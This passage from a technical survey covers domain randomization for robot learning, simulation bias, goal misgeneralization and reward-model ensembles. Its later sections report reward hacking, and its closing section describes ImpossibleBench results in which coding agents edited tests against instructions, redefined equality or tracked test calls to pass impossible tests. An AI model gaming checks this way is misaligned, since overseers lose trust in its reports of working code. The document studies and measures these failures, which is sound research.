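Individual fitted parameters may still be wrong. Chebotar and colleagues found that joint compliance and damping had somewhat opposite effects, so an error in one could offset an error in the other. A simulation with both errors can reproduce the recorded movement and still be wrong for a faster one.

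SimOpt calculates the reward only in simulation, which is convenient because rewards can be hard to measure on a real robot. But this means that the real runs cannot reveal a flaw in the reward function. If a policy earns its simulated reward by doing the wrong thing, and the real robot does the same wrong thing, the discrepancy D between the simulated and real trajectories is zero and the algorithm makes no correction.

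*BayesSim* (2019), by Ramos, Possas and Fox, and *DROPO* (2022), by Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, also fit the distribution to real data. *DORAEMON* (2023), by Tiboni and other colleagues, instead widens the distribution as far as it can while the policy still succeeds often enough. Like automatic domain randomization, it measures success only in simulation, so it runs the same risk of missing shared artefacts.

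### What narrow and wide ranges cost

Chebotar and colleagues also tested how wide ranges affect learning in a simulated version of the drawer task, randomizing only the cabinet's sideways position. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, the policy learned to open the drawer. With 10 cm, it learned to reach the handle but not to open the drawer. SimOpt started with the narrow range and adapted to a cabinet 15 cm away in three rounds and to one 22 cm away in five.

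This comparison somewhat favours SimOpt. The policies had small networks and trained for only 200 iterations, and a larger network or gradual widening of the range might have coped with the 10 cm spread. A policy trained successfully on the wide range would also work for many cabinet positions, while SimOpt has to adapt to each new one. In the peg task, however, more training would not have solved the problem, because wide ranges produced pegs too large for the hole and ropes too short to reach it, making many of the simulated tasks impossible.

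Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, propose a way to measure how much random variation interferes with selection. They score the whole population twice, with different random conditions each time, and compare each candidate's two ranks. Their measure is

IV = (1/s) Σ |r₁ − r₂|/(s − 1)

where s is the size of the population and r₁ and r₂ are a candidate's two ranks. If variation has no effect on the ranking, IV is 0. If the ranking is pure chance, IV is about 1/3. In a population of 40, a candidate that drops from 1st to 14th place contributes 13/39, exactly 1/3, so if the average candidate moved that far, the scores would contain almost no information about which candidates were better.

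Carvalho and Nolfi evolved controllers for five simulated walking and hopping robots. Evolution still made progress when variation greatly affected how candidates ranked. It tolerated noise in the motor commands much better than variation in the starting posture. This may be because motor noise partly averages out over an episode of up to 1,000 steps, while a bad starting posture can spoil the whole episode. Scoring each candidate over more trials did not always help.

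Robots evolved with variation also often outperformed the others in tests without variation. Seth's simulated Khepera had also evolved faster with noise. Wide variation therefore does not always reduce performance under ordinary conditions, but Carvalho and Nolfi tested only two kinds of variation, and only in simulation.

Ranges that are too narrow can hurt performance much more on a real robot, as Peng and colleagues found when they stopped randomizing the time between actions. But *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), Xie and co-workers' case study of a four-legged robot, questions whether the physics needs to be randomized widely. Muratore and colleagues cite it when they advise designers to identify the essential parameters first. For example, the length of a pendulum is essential to balancing it, while the mass of an idealized rolling ball does not affect how it rolls.

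Muratore and colleagues recommend matching the noise in a simulation to how precisely the real robot can measure its own state. Weaker noise is pointless, and much stronger noise prevents learning. Randomizing only a few parameters at first saves computation, because the amount needed to estimate a policy's average performance rises steeply with their number.

### Choosing what to measure, vary or correct

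Researchers randomize different things for different kinds of robot. According to Muratore and colleagues, most papers on walking robots stress varying the terrain and the model of contact with the ground, while drones benefit from random pushes that imitate gusts of wind. Simulations of many robots also add random delays and noise to the motors. A designer can measure the mass of a walking robot's leg once, but the ground changes as the robot moves, so a single measurement of friction would be of little use.

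Some of a simulator's errors do not correspond to any of its parameters. *ASAP* (2025), by He, Gao and colleagues, corrects for these errors by training a neural network on recordings of a real humanoid robot's movements. The network adjusts the commands to the simulated motors so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did. The policy then trains further in the corrected simulator and runs on the real robot without the network.

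This correction can compensate for a wider range of errors than SimOpt, which can only adjust the simulator's existing parameters. But it works through the motors, so it cannot reproduce every effect of a slippery floor, for example. It is also less reliable for movements unlike the recorded ones. A policy that trains for long enough in the corrected simulator could find those movements and exploit the correction itself, which is a reason to keep recording as the policy changes.

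Designers often train many policies with different randomization settings and then have to choose one. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, needed 60 to 75 minutes of robot time to evaluate one policy for lifting a small cube. They therefore developed a way to rank policies without running them on the robot, by multiplying two scores:

- The first is the policy's performance in simulated scenes that it did not train on.
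- The second measures how familiar real camera images are to the policy's network. A statistical model of the network's internal activity during training estimates how likely its activity on the real images would be.

The program rescales each score so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. A policy that is worst on either score therefore gets a total of 0, however well it does on the other.

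Leibovich and colleagues checked the rankings against more than 130 hours of real trials with 60 policies. The combined score ranked the policies more accurately than either score alone, and needed only dozens of real images. This makes it an easy way to find policies that depend on how the simulation looks. But the policy never moves the robot during the check, so a policy whose grip works only because of the simulator's contact model could still get a high score.

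### Tests on a single robot

A simulator fitted to data from one robot can reproduce that robot's peculiarities. If one of the robot's motors is unusually weak, the weakness affects every real test, and a policy can come to depend on it, just as Thompson's first tone discriminator depended on one chip. More tests on the same robot measure the weakness more precisely but don't show whether other robots have it.

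A simple calculation shows the limit. Suppose that some parameter, such as joint friction, varies between robots with variance τ², and that each measurement has an error with variance σ². A researcher makes n measurements, divided equally among m robots, and uses the average to predict the value for a new robot. The variance of the prediction error is

τ²(1 + 1/m) + σ²/n

With one robot, the expected squared error can never fall below 2τ², however many measurements the researcher makes. If τ and σ are both 3%, 20 measurements of one robot give a typical error of about 4.3%, while four measurements of each of five robots give about 3.4%. More importantly, the differences between the five robots provide an estimate of τ, and so of how widely to randomize the parameter. Measurements of one robot provide no estimate of τ and may lead the researcher to choose a range that is far too narrow.

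In *Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams*, Bongard (2009) sped up self-modelling by having several four-legged robots with similar bodies share their self-models. Although the purpose was speed, comparing the models could also separate what the robots have in common from what is peculiar to one of them.

A single robot also changes over time. OpenAI's 2018 block-turning policy did much worse a year later, after changes to the robot hand and its equipment. A distribution fitted closely to the hand as it was in 2018 would have had the same problem unless someone refitted it.

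The laboratory can be another shared condition. Leibovich and colleagues shaded their windows and used only artificial light so that all 60 policies would face the same test. This made the comparison fair, but a policy that depended on that lighting would not have ranked lower for it.

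## What theory says a set of training conditions can guarantee, 2018 to 2026

A good average over the tested conditions can mislead a designer in two ways. The tested conditions may be a lucky sample from the training distribution, or that distribution may omit conditions the hardware will meet in the real world. Drawing more conditions from the same distribution reduces only the first risk.

### Why the best score is too high

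Let J(θ) be the average return of a policy with weights θ over the whole distribution of simulators, and let Ĵ_n(θ) be its average return over n simulators drawn from that distribution. If the policy is chosen before the simulators are drawn, Ĵ_n(θ) equals J(θ) on average. But training selects the policy with the highest Ĵ_n, so it favours policies that happen to suit the sample.

The size of this effect is never negative. For any fixed policy θ′ and any sample,

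Ĵ_n(θ′) ≤ max_θ Ĵ_n(θ)

Averaging both sides over all possible samples turns the left side into J(θ′). The result holds for every θ′, including the best one, so

max_θ J(θ) ≤ E[max_θ Ĵ_n(θ)]

The difference between the two sides is the *simulation optimization bias*. The policy that scores highest on the sample has a true average of at most max_θ J(θ), so in expectation, its sample score exceeds its true average by at least this bias.

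In an invented example, ten policies each succeed in a random half of all simulators, independently of one another, so each has a true average of 0.5. If each policy runs in five simulators, the best of the ten will score about 0.83 on average. With 100 simulators, the best will score about 0.58.

The bias shrinks or stays the same as n increases. An average over n + 1 simulators equals the mean of the n + 1 averages obtained by leaving out one simulator at a time. A single policy has to do well on all of these smaller samples, so its average score across them can't exceed the average achieved by using the best policy for each.

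Hobbs and Hepenstal had described this optimistic bias in 1989 for linear programs. Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, brought the idea to robot learning. They applied the name to a closely related quantity, the shortfall max_θ J(θ) − J(θ_c) of a candidate policy θ_c. Their algorithm, SPOTA, estimates an upper limit on this shortfall and uses it to decide when to stop training:

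1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw several new sets. For each one, start from the candidate and train a reference policy on that set.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the reference's own simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise. Record how much better the reference does, and count negative differences as zero.
4. Resample these differences many times to calculate an upper confidence limit on their mean.
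5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen threshold β. Otherwise, repeat the process with more simulators.

Each reference policy has an advantage because it trained on the simulators used in the comparison, so the estimate should err towards caution. But this reasoning holds only if the reference policies are the best possible, and training may find only mediocre ones. The estimate also takes a lot of extra training. With ten reference policies, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only one eleventh of the training simulators go to the policy that the robot will use.

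When SPOTA stops, the candidate should lose at most β, with roughly the chosen confidence, in other simulators *from the same distribution*. If every simulator allows the same impossible movement, the candidate and the reference policies can all exploit it. The differences between them will then be small, and training will stop.

Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on a simulated robot arm that had to balance a ball on a plate. They trained policies in one physics engine, Vortex, and tested them in another, Bullet. The learned policies did worse in Bullet, but those trained with randomization lost less performance than one trained without it. The researchers acknowledge that their confidence limit does not cover this test, because the two engines process some parameters, such as friction coefficients, differently.

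### Counting the accidents that survive

In an invented example, each accident is present in a fraction p of all conditions, and K tests are drawn independently. An accident is present in all K tests with probability p^K, so the tests are more likely to miss accidents that are present in more conditions.

| Number of tests K | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999999 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 66% | over 99.99% | 100% |
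| 5 | 3% | 59% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 7 million | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.09% | 100% |

Suppose there are 1,000 possible accidents, each present in any one training condition with probability p = 0.5. About 60 would be present on all four of Thompson and Layzell's chips, and about one in all ten trials of a T-maze evaluation. None is likely to be present in all of the seven million or more sets of parameters that OpenAI's hand policy trained on.

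A search that uses the same four chips throughout tests designs under only four conditions, however many generations it runs. Jakobi drew ten new conditions for every evaluation, so a controller that survived several evaluations had to pass many more than ten.

The number of possible accidents matters less than how common each one is. For 1,000 accidents with p = 0.5, 15 tests reduce the chance that any survives to about 3%, and 25 tests do the same for a million. But for 1,000 accidents with p = 0.9, it takes 94 tests to bring the chance below 5%. At p = 1, the accident is a shared artefact and survives any number of tests.

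The count is too optimistic in two respects. First, when the score is an average, an accident can be worth exploiting even if it is missing from some tests. Strategy B in the earlier example needed its accident in only eight of ten tests, and about 55 of the 1,000 accidents with p = 0.5 would be present in at least that many.

Real tests may also be less independent than the formula assumes. Suppose a quirk appears on every chip in half of all production batches and on no chips in the rest. Ten chips from one batch will then all have the quirk half the time, while ten chips from different batches will all have it about once in a thousand times. Using chips from separate batches, as Thompson proposed, was therefore at least as important as the number of chips.

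### How close a randomized policy comes to the best one

The count concerns single accidents and does not estimate how well a trained policy will perform in reality. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) derived limits on how far such a policy can fall short of the best possible real-world policy.

In their model, there are M simulators with the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics. Each episode lasts H steps and uses one simulator, drawn at random with equal probability, and the agent does not know which. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1. For a policy π, the gap is

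Gap(π) = V*_real − V^π_real

where V^π_real is the expected return of π in reality and V*_real is the highest return that any policy could achieve there. The gap can't be larger than H. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the best possible average, and that one of the M simulators is an exact copy of the real world.

Their central argument is short. Suppose someone could design a policy whose gap is at most C in every simulator. The domain-randomized policy has the best average return, so its average gap is also at most C. No gap is negative, so if training draws the real world's copy with probability ν, then ν × Gap ≤ C, and

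Gap ≤ C/ν

With M equally likely simulators, this equals MC. The division by ν is needed because training optimizes the average, and a rare simulator in which the policy does badly may be the one that matches reality.

The remaining task is to find a policy for which C is small. Chen and colleagues construct one that explores, identifies which simulator it is in, and then acts accordingly. This requires memory, and they show that the worst-case gap can't grow more slowly than H for a policy without it. OpenAI's hand policies appeared to identify some of their conditions in the same way.

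The size of the bound depends on how easily the policy can tell the simulators apart:

| Set of simulators | Result for the gap, apart from constant factors |
|---|---|
| Finite, every pair clearly different | at most D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ)/δ⁴ |
| Finite, some pairs possibly very similar | at most D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
| Infinite, smooth near reality | at most about √H/ν + Lε, leaving out D, logarithms and a measure of the set's complexity |
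| Infinite, not smooth near reality | can be proportional to H |

Here S is the number of states, and D is an upper bound on the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The *separation condition* in the first row requires every pair of simulators to have at least one state and action for which their next-state probabilities differ by a total of at least δ. A policy can then go to that state, try the action several times and rule out one of the two simulators.

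Without separation between simulators, identifying the simulator may be impossible, but mistaking one simulator for a very similar one loses less per step. The gap then grows roughly as √H, so an episode 100 times as long has about ten times the total loss and a tenth of the loss per step. Chen and colleagues prove that for any policy there is some set of simulators on which the gap is at least proportional to √(DMH), so no training method can avoid this growth in general.

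The limit D matters because exploration involves mistakes. If a mistake is irreversible, the policy may lose the rest of the episode before learning anything, and the gap can be proportional to H. OpenAI's block task did not meet this condition, because dropping the block ended the trial.

With continuous parameters such as friction, the chance of drawing reality's exact values is zero. The *smoothness condition* therefore requires training to have a positive probability ν of drawing a simulator within a distance ε of reality. It also requires the policy's return to differ between any two such simulators by at most L times the distance between them. Leibovich and colleagues say domain randomization rests on a similar hypothesis, that the real world has a positive probability under the training distribution.

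A positive probability can still be tiny. Suppose a simulator is close enough to reality only when each independent parameter falls within a particular tenth of its range. Then ν is 1/1,000 with three parameters and 10⁻⁹⁵ with the 95 that Peng and colleagues varied. Many of those 95 probably had little effect on the task, so this calculation exaggerates the problem. Still, although wider ranges are more likely to include reality, they also make it a smaller part of what the policy trains for.

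The bounds are also too loose to certify a particular robot. Even ignoring the constants and D, the bound for similar simulators is smaller than H only if H is greater than M³. For 100 simulators, that requires episodes of more than a million steps. The results are more useful for identifying what domain randomization depends on. If the real world is among the simulators and the policy has memory and time to recover from mistakes, training without real data can work.

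### What real recordings add

If real data can make ν larger, the bound C/ν gets smaller. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, studied methods such as DROPO, which fit the distribution of simulators to existing recordings before training begins. The recordings consist of N transitions, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The method chooses the mean μ and covariance Σ of a normal distribution over the parameters ξ to maximize

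Σ_transitions log E_{ξ∼N(μ,Σ)} [P_ξ(s′ | s, a)]

In words, it looks for the distribution of simulators under which the recorded transitions were most likely.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero as N grows. For a finite set of simulators, an algorithm with this property will eventually give the true one a probability of at least 1/2. The gap is then at most 2C by the argument above, compared with 100C for 100 equally likely simulators. However, the theorems do not specify how many recordings are enough.

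They also improved Chen and colleagues' original bound for clearly different simulators, so that the gap grows with log(MH) instead of log³(MH). The table above gives Chen and colleagues' published formula, whose log² factor contains both M and H. The improved version removes them from that factor.

One condition for convergence is that the recordings determine the parameters. If a robot has only ever moved slowly, two simulators that differ only at high speed will fit its recordings equally well, and more slow recordings will not help. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the method then converges to the set of distributions that fit equally well, but it may settle on any of them. If training produces a fast policy, that policy will depend on the high-speed behaviour that the recordings left undetermined. SimOpt reduces this risk by recording each new policy.

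The other main condition is again that the true system is one of the simulators. Losing the random variation then does no harm, because the one remaining simulator is correct. Otherwise, a large data set can make the method assign high confidence to a single wrong simulator, whose errors the policy can then exploit.

### Sharper results for linear systems

Researchers have more precise results for *linear quadratic control*, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, usually plus noise, and the cost is a quadratic function of the current state and action. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares three ways to design a controller from N samples of an unknown system. The first uses only the single best estimate of the system, the second, domain randomization, minimizes the average cost over a distribution of systems,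 and the third, robust control, designs for the worst case.

With a suitable distribution, domain randomization improves at the best possible rate when the amount of data, N, is large, and so does treating the best estimate as correct. For robust control, the paper improves the known bound on the excess cost from 1/√N to 1/N, so 100 times as much data lowers the bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10. The new bound is still larger than the one for domain randomization, and the researchers conjecture that the difference is a lasting penalty for caution. This supports domain randomization when the data identify the system well, but it is little evidence about a system with a different structure.

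Chen and colleagues assumed that training finds the best average policy. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) examines when gradient-based training converges for linear systems. It also notes that redrawing the randomized parameters at every time step produces controllers that are robust mainly on average, which gives some theoretical support to the usual practice of fixing them for an episode.

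*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that lowers the average cost over the sampled systems at every step and keeps the controlled systems stable. Under an additional condition, it converges to the best controller for the sample. The paper leaves nonlinear systems and finite-data guarantees to future work. Finding the best controller for the sample does not remove the simulation optimization bias, which comes from choosing the policy that performs best on that sample.

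### When reality lies outside the training range

Training without real data produces the same policy whatever the real world is like. If the real world can differ from the simulators in any way at all, that policy could fail in it. Any guarantee must therefore assume something about how the real world resembles the simulators.

The mildest case is a parameter slightly outside its training range. If performance changes gradually with the parameter, the loss will be small. Muratore and colleagues tested their ball-balancing policy on a grid of parameter values that extended beyond the training ranges. The policy handled every ball mass they tried and significant changes in more sensitive parameters, but it failed in some extreme combinations, such as a very slippery plate with a long delay. Such tests can show how much change in known parameters a policy tolerates, but they don't cover effects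 that the simulator leaves out.

Fickinger and colleagues also give a bound for this harder case. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real and fitted probabilities for the next state. It is 0 if they are identical everywhere and 1 if they have no outcomes in common for some state and action. Then

Gap in reality ≤ Gap in the fitted simulator + 2H²Δ

(Their theorem has a factor of 4, but the proof gives 2.) The fitted simulator here effectively redraws its parameters at every step.

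Because of the H² factor, the bound is informative for a 1,000-step episode only if Δ is below 0.0005, since the gap can't exceed 1,000 anyway. A single state in which the simulator allows an impossible movement can make Δ equal to 1. An error of a millimetre in a deterministic simulator can do the same, because the one outcome it predicts never occurs. The bound does not distinguish a harmless error from one that a policy can exploit.

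A bound that varies from state to state is more useful than a constant one, because a controller can avoid the states where the mismatch may be large. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a function γ(x, u) that limits how far a simulator's average next state can be from that of a reference system, for every state x and input u. The limit holds with a chosen probability and becomes tighter with more simulated samples, which are easy to generate but cannot replace measurements of the robot.

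Real trials can also show whether simulated scores predict real ones. In their 2021 review, Muratore and colleagues describe a measure by Kadian and co-workers, the correlation between policies' scores in simulation and in reality. A value near 1 means that policies with better simulated scores also tend to score better in reality, while a value near 0 suggests that policies are exploiting the simulator. Because the measure includes the real robot, it can expose an artefact shared by every simulator, which the SPOTA estimate cannot.

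Neither a high correlation nor a small gap rules out a scoring flaw. Chen and colleagues use the same reward in every simulator and in reality, so if that reward is flawed, a policy with a gap of zero exploits the flaw as well as possible. They note that their results extend easily to rewards that vary between simulators, but the real task's reward would still have to be among them.

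## Varying the reward and its checks as well as the physics, 2019 to 2026

Muratore and colleagues' list of what robotics researchers commonly randomize does not include the reward. This rarely matters when the reward is a simple measurement, such as the distance from a puck to its target. But some rewards come from more complicated and fallible systems, such as a neural network that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer, or a program that scores an AI agent's code by running tests on it. An optimizer can exploit errors in these scores as well as errors in the physics.

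### Hide-and-seek in varied arenas

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in teams. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents could move by applying force to themselves, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward.

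For each game, the program randomly chose one to three hiders, one to three seekers and three to nine boxes. It also randomized the box shapes, the walls and rooms, and the starting positions. Baker and colleagues list no variation in the physics, and the rules for moving, grabbing and scoring were the same in every game.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it was not touching the ground, and if it was gripping the box beneath it, the box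 moved too.

Box surfing relied on an artefact of the movement rule, which was the same in every arena. Varying the arenas did not prevent it and may have helped it to emerge. Box surfing appeared in all three versions of the game with random walls. Without random walls, agents never got that far, and in the least varied version they got no further than the second of the six stages. Surfing depends on earlier strategies, so varied arenas probably helped agents learn skills in general, including those needed for the exploit.

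The hiders responded by locking every box before building a shelter. This made surfing harder but didn't change the movement rule, and teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

Packt Hub also reports that hiders used flaws in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and that seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away endlessly. Running away did not need unrealistic physics, because the score rewarded staying out of sight at any distance. Baker and colleagues stopped it by adding a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

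*AgentGarten* (2026) repeated the game with a pretrained agent on each side, and the agents developed strategies that mirrored the main stages of 2019.

### A coin that was always in the same place

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else scored. Each level had a different generated layout, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

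Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. It differs from a scoring flaw because the agent's score falls when the conditions change. The coin's position was an artefact shared by all the training levels, so varying their layouts could not expose it.

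An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59.13% of the randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.50%. This small difference suggests that the trained agent was hardly seeking the coin, and it may have collected more only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the 59% success rate could be mistaken for partial understanding of the task.

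Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that larger shares reduced it further. The effect is surprisingly large given how little the average score changes. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets about 55% of the misplaced ones, it loses only about 0.02 × 0.45, or 0.9%, of the possible reward. The variation does not have to cover every position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

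Other tasks needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

### Making rare levels common

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured what share of training levels must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. Suppose that share is α, meaning the two goals require different behaviour in a fraction α of the levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within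 ε of the best average return and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at a policy with the wrong goal.

They tested this in three maze games, varying α from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary domain randomization, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games until α reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

Training that targets the policy's failures can make better use of rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two methods that store levels with high estimated regret, which is the policy's shortfall from the best possible return, and train on them. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so such levels soon fill the store. In the game with cheese in the corner, both methods produced the right goal at α = 1%, where domain randomization failed.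 The more flexible method also makes small edits to the stored levels. When given exact regret values, it was robust in all three games at every α above zero that the researchers tried.

In practice, nobody knows the best possible return in a level. The usual estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there, which is too low if the agent has never played the level well. In a game with keys and chests, this error made the more flexible method do worse than domain randomization. If α is zero, neither method can store a revealing level unless the edits happen to create one.

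These methods also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that in one level in 1,000 the program awards the points meant for reaching the cheese when the policy touches a wall. A policy that looks for the cheese then appears to have high regret in that level, because it could have scored more. The method will train on the level repeatedly until the policy touches the wall. Searching for high regret is therefore useful for correcting a policy when the reward is right, but it will also find rare errors in the reward and train the policy to exploit them.

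### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models often train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt x and record which one each person prefers. A common method fits a function r so that the probability of preferring answer y₂ to answer y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training then adjusts the language model to raise r, or the model generates several answers and a program keeps the one with the highest r. Both methods can favour answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

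An ensemble combines several reward models, much as Thompson combined several chips. Averaging their scores limits how much an answer can gain from one model's mistake. Taking the lowest score is stricter, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that doing so protects against overestimates as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. A compromise is to subtract a penalty from the average when the models disagree.

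Suppose a good answer scores 0.5 from all five members of an ensemble, and a bad answer scores 0.3 from four members and 1.0 from the fifth. The bad answer ranks higher on the fifth member's score alone, but its average across the ensemble is 0.44 and its lowest score is 0.3, so the good answer wins under either rule. If all five members give the bad answer 0.8, it wins under both rules and under the one that penalizes disagreement.

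Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how often the members of a reward-model ensemble share their mistakes. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each one into a reward model five times with different seeds, making 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models in each group of 25 predicted human preferences almost equally well. But when two models with different pretraining chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

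The researchers compared ensembles of five models that had different pretraining with ensembles of five that shared it. One task was to summarize posts from the website Reddit. A program generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest average score. A larger reward model then compared this summary with one from the original language model:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
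|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The improvement from different pretraining resembles the benefit of taking chips from different production batches, because members that share an early history tend to share the chance flaws it produced. The rule for combining scores mattered less. Averaging usually did about as well as any other rule, and taking the lowest score generally did worse, although more cautious rules had a slight advantage with small models.

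The larger reward model had been trained on the same human preferences, so it was not an entirely independent check. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a language model not trained on those data. Both evaluations showed that ensembles helped, but the language model's showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

Even in the ensembles whose members had different pretraining, the members had errors in common. In the human preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After the assistant was trained against the ensemble, about 50% of its answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. On another task, where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes.

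Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models gave similar scores because training had moved the answers far from the models' own training data, where the models all extrapolated in the same wrong way. Some of the shared preference may have come from the people who supplied the data, since the summaries they preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected, and optimization then made this slight preference extreme.

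### What agreement between judges can hide

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a simple formula for the effect of shared errors. Suppose that J judges each have an error of variance σ² and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With two judges, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, the same as for Meeden's two light sensors. With five judges, it is 0.2σ² if ρ = 0 and 0.6σ² if ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

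The variance describes the error in a typical answer, but an optimizer selects answers with unusually large errors in their favour. Afrin and Shihab show that if a program chooses the best-scoring of K answers, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the average error. This limit doubles when K rises from 10 to 10,000, so a shared error that looks harmless in a small test can matter more in a longer search.

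Disagreement among judges does not reveal errors they all share. If every judge adds 0.5 to any answer written as a list, their scores will match those that accurate judges would give if lists really were better by 0.5, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Thompson and Layzell likewise needed a digital simulation, as well as their four chips, to show that their circuit did not depend on stray effects common to all the chips.

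The outside check for judges might be a human rating or a program that verifies the answer exactly. Afrin and Shihab point out that random errors in the outside check look like an error shared by all the judges, because they change every comparison by the same amount. Two checks with independent errors solve this problem. It helps if the checks work in different ways, since two similar language models may make the same mistakes.

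Later work has tried to make ensembles less computationally demanding and more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share all but the final layers of one network, and others whose members each have a separate small set of added weights. The ensembles with separate weights protected better against reward hacking, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that members with more in common protect less. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model.

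### Tests that contradict the task

AI agents that write software usually have to pass automatic tests, which they can often do without completing the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this by altering the tests so that no correct program could pass them, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3 or adding a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the agents that the written description of the task took priority over the tests, so any pass meant that the agent had broken its instructions, and the pass rate directly measured cheating.

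Altering the tests serves the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun. An agent that wants to follow the description and one that wants to pass the tests may write the same program when the tests are ordinary, but the altered tests distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues used the altered tasks to measure existing agents rather than to train new ones.

When one expected answer was changed to a wrong one, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks that involved fixing real bugs in large programs, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others redefined equality so that any comparison would succeed, or wrote programs that counted how often a test had called them and changed their answers accordingly.

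Zhong and colleagues then varied the instructions and the agent's options. These are GPT-5's cheating rates on tests that contradicted each other:

| Change | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, including to stop and report faulty tests | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Real bugs | 66% | 54% |
| A way to end the task and ask for human help | Real bugs | 54% | 9% |

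The option to ask for help also worked well for OpenAI's o3, but much less well for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter wording alone did little for GPT-5 on the more realistic tasks.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance but left several ways to cheat. These changes close loopholes without changing what the agent tries to do, so an agent that can't see the tests may be just as likely to cheat if given the chance.

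### Changing the wording but not the check

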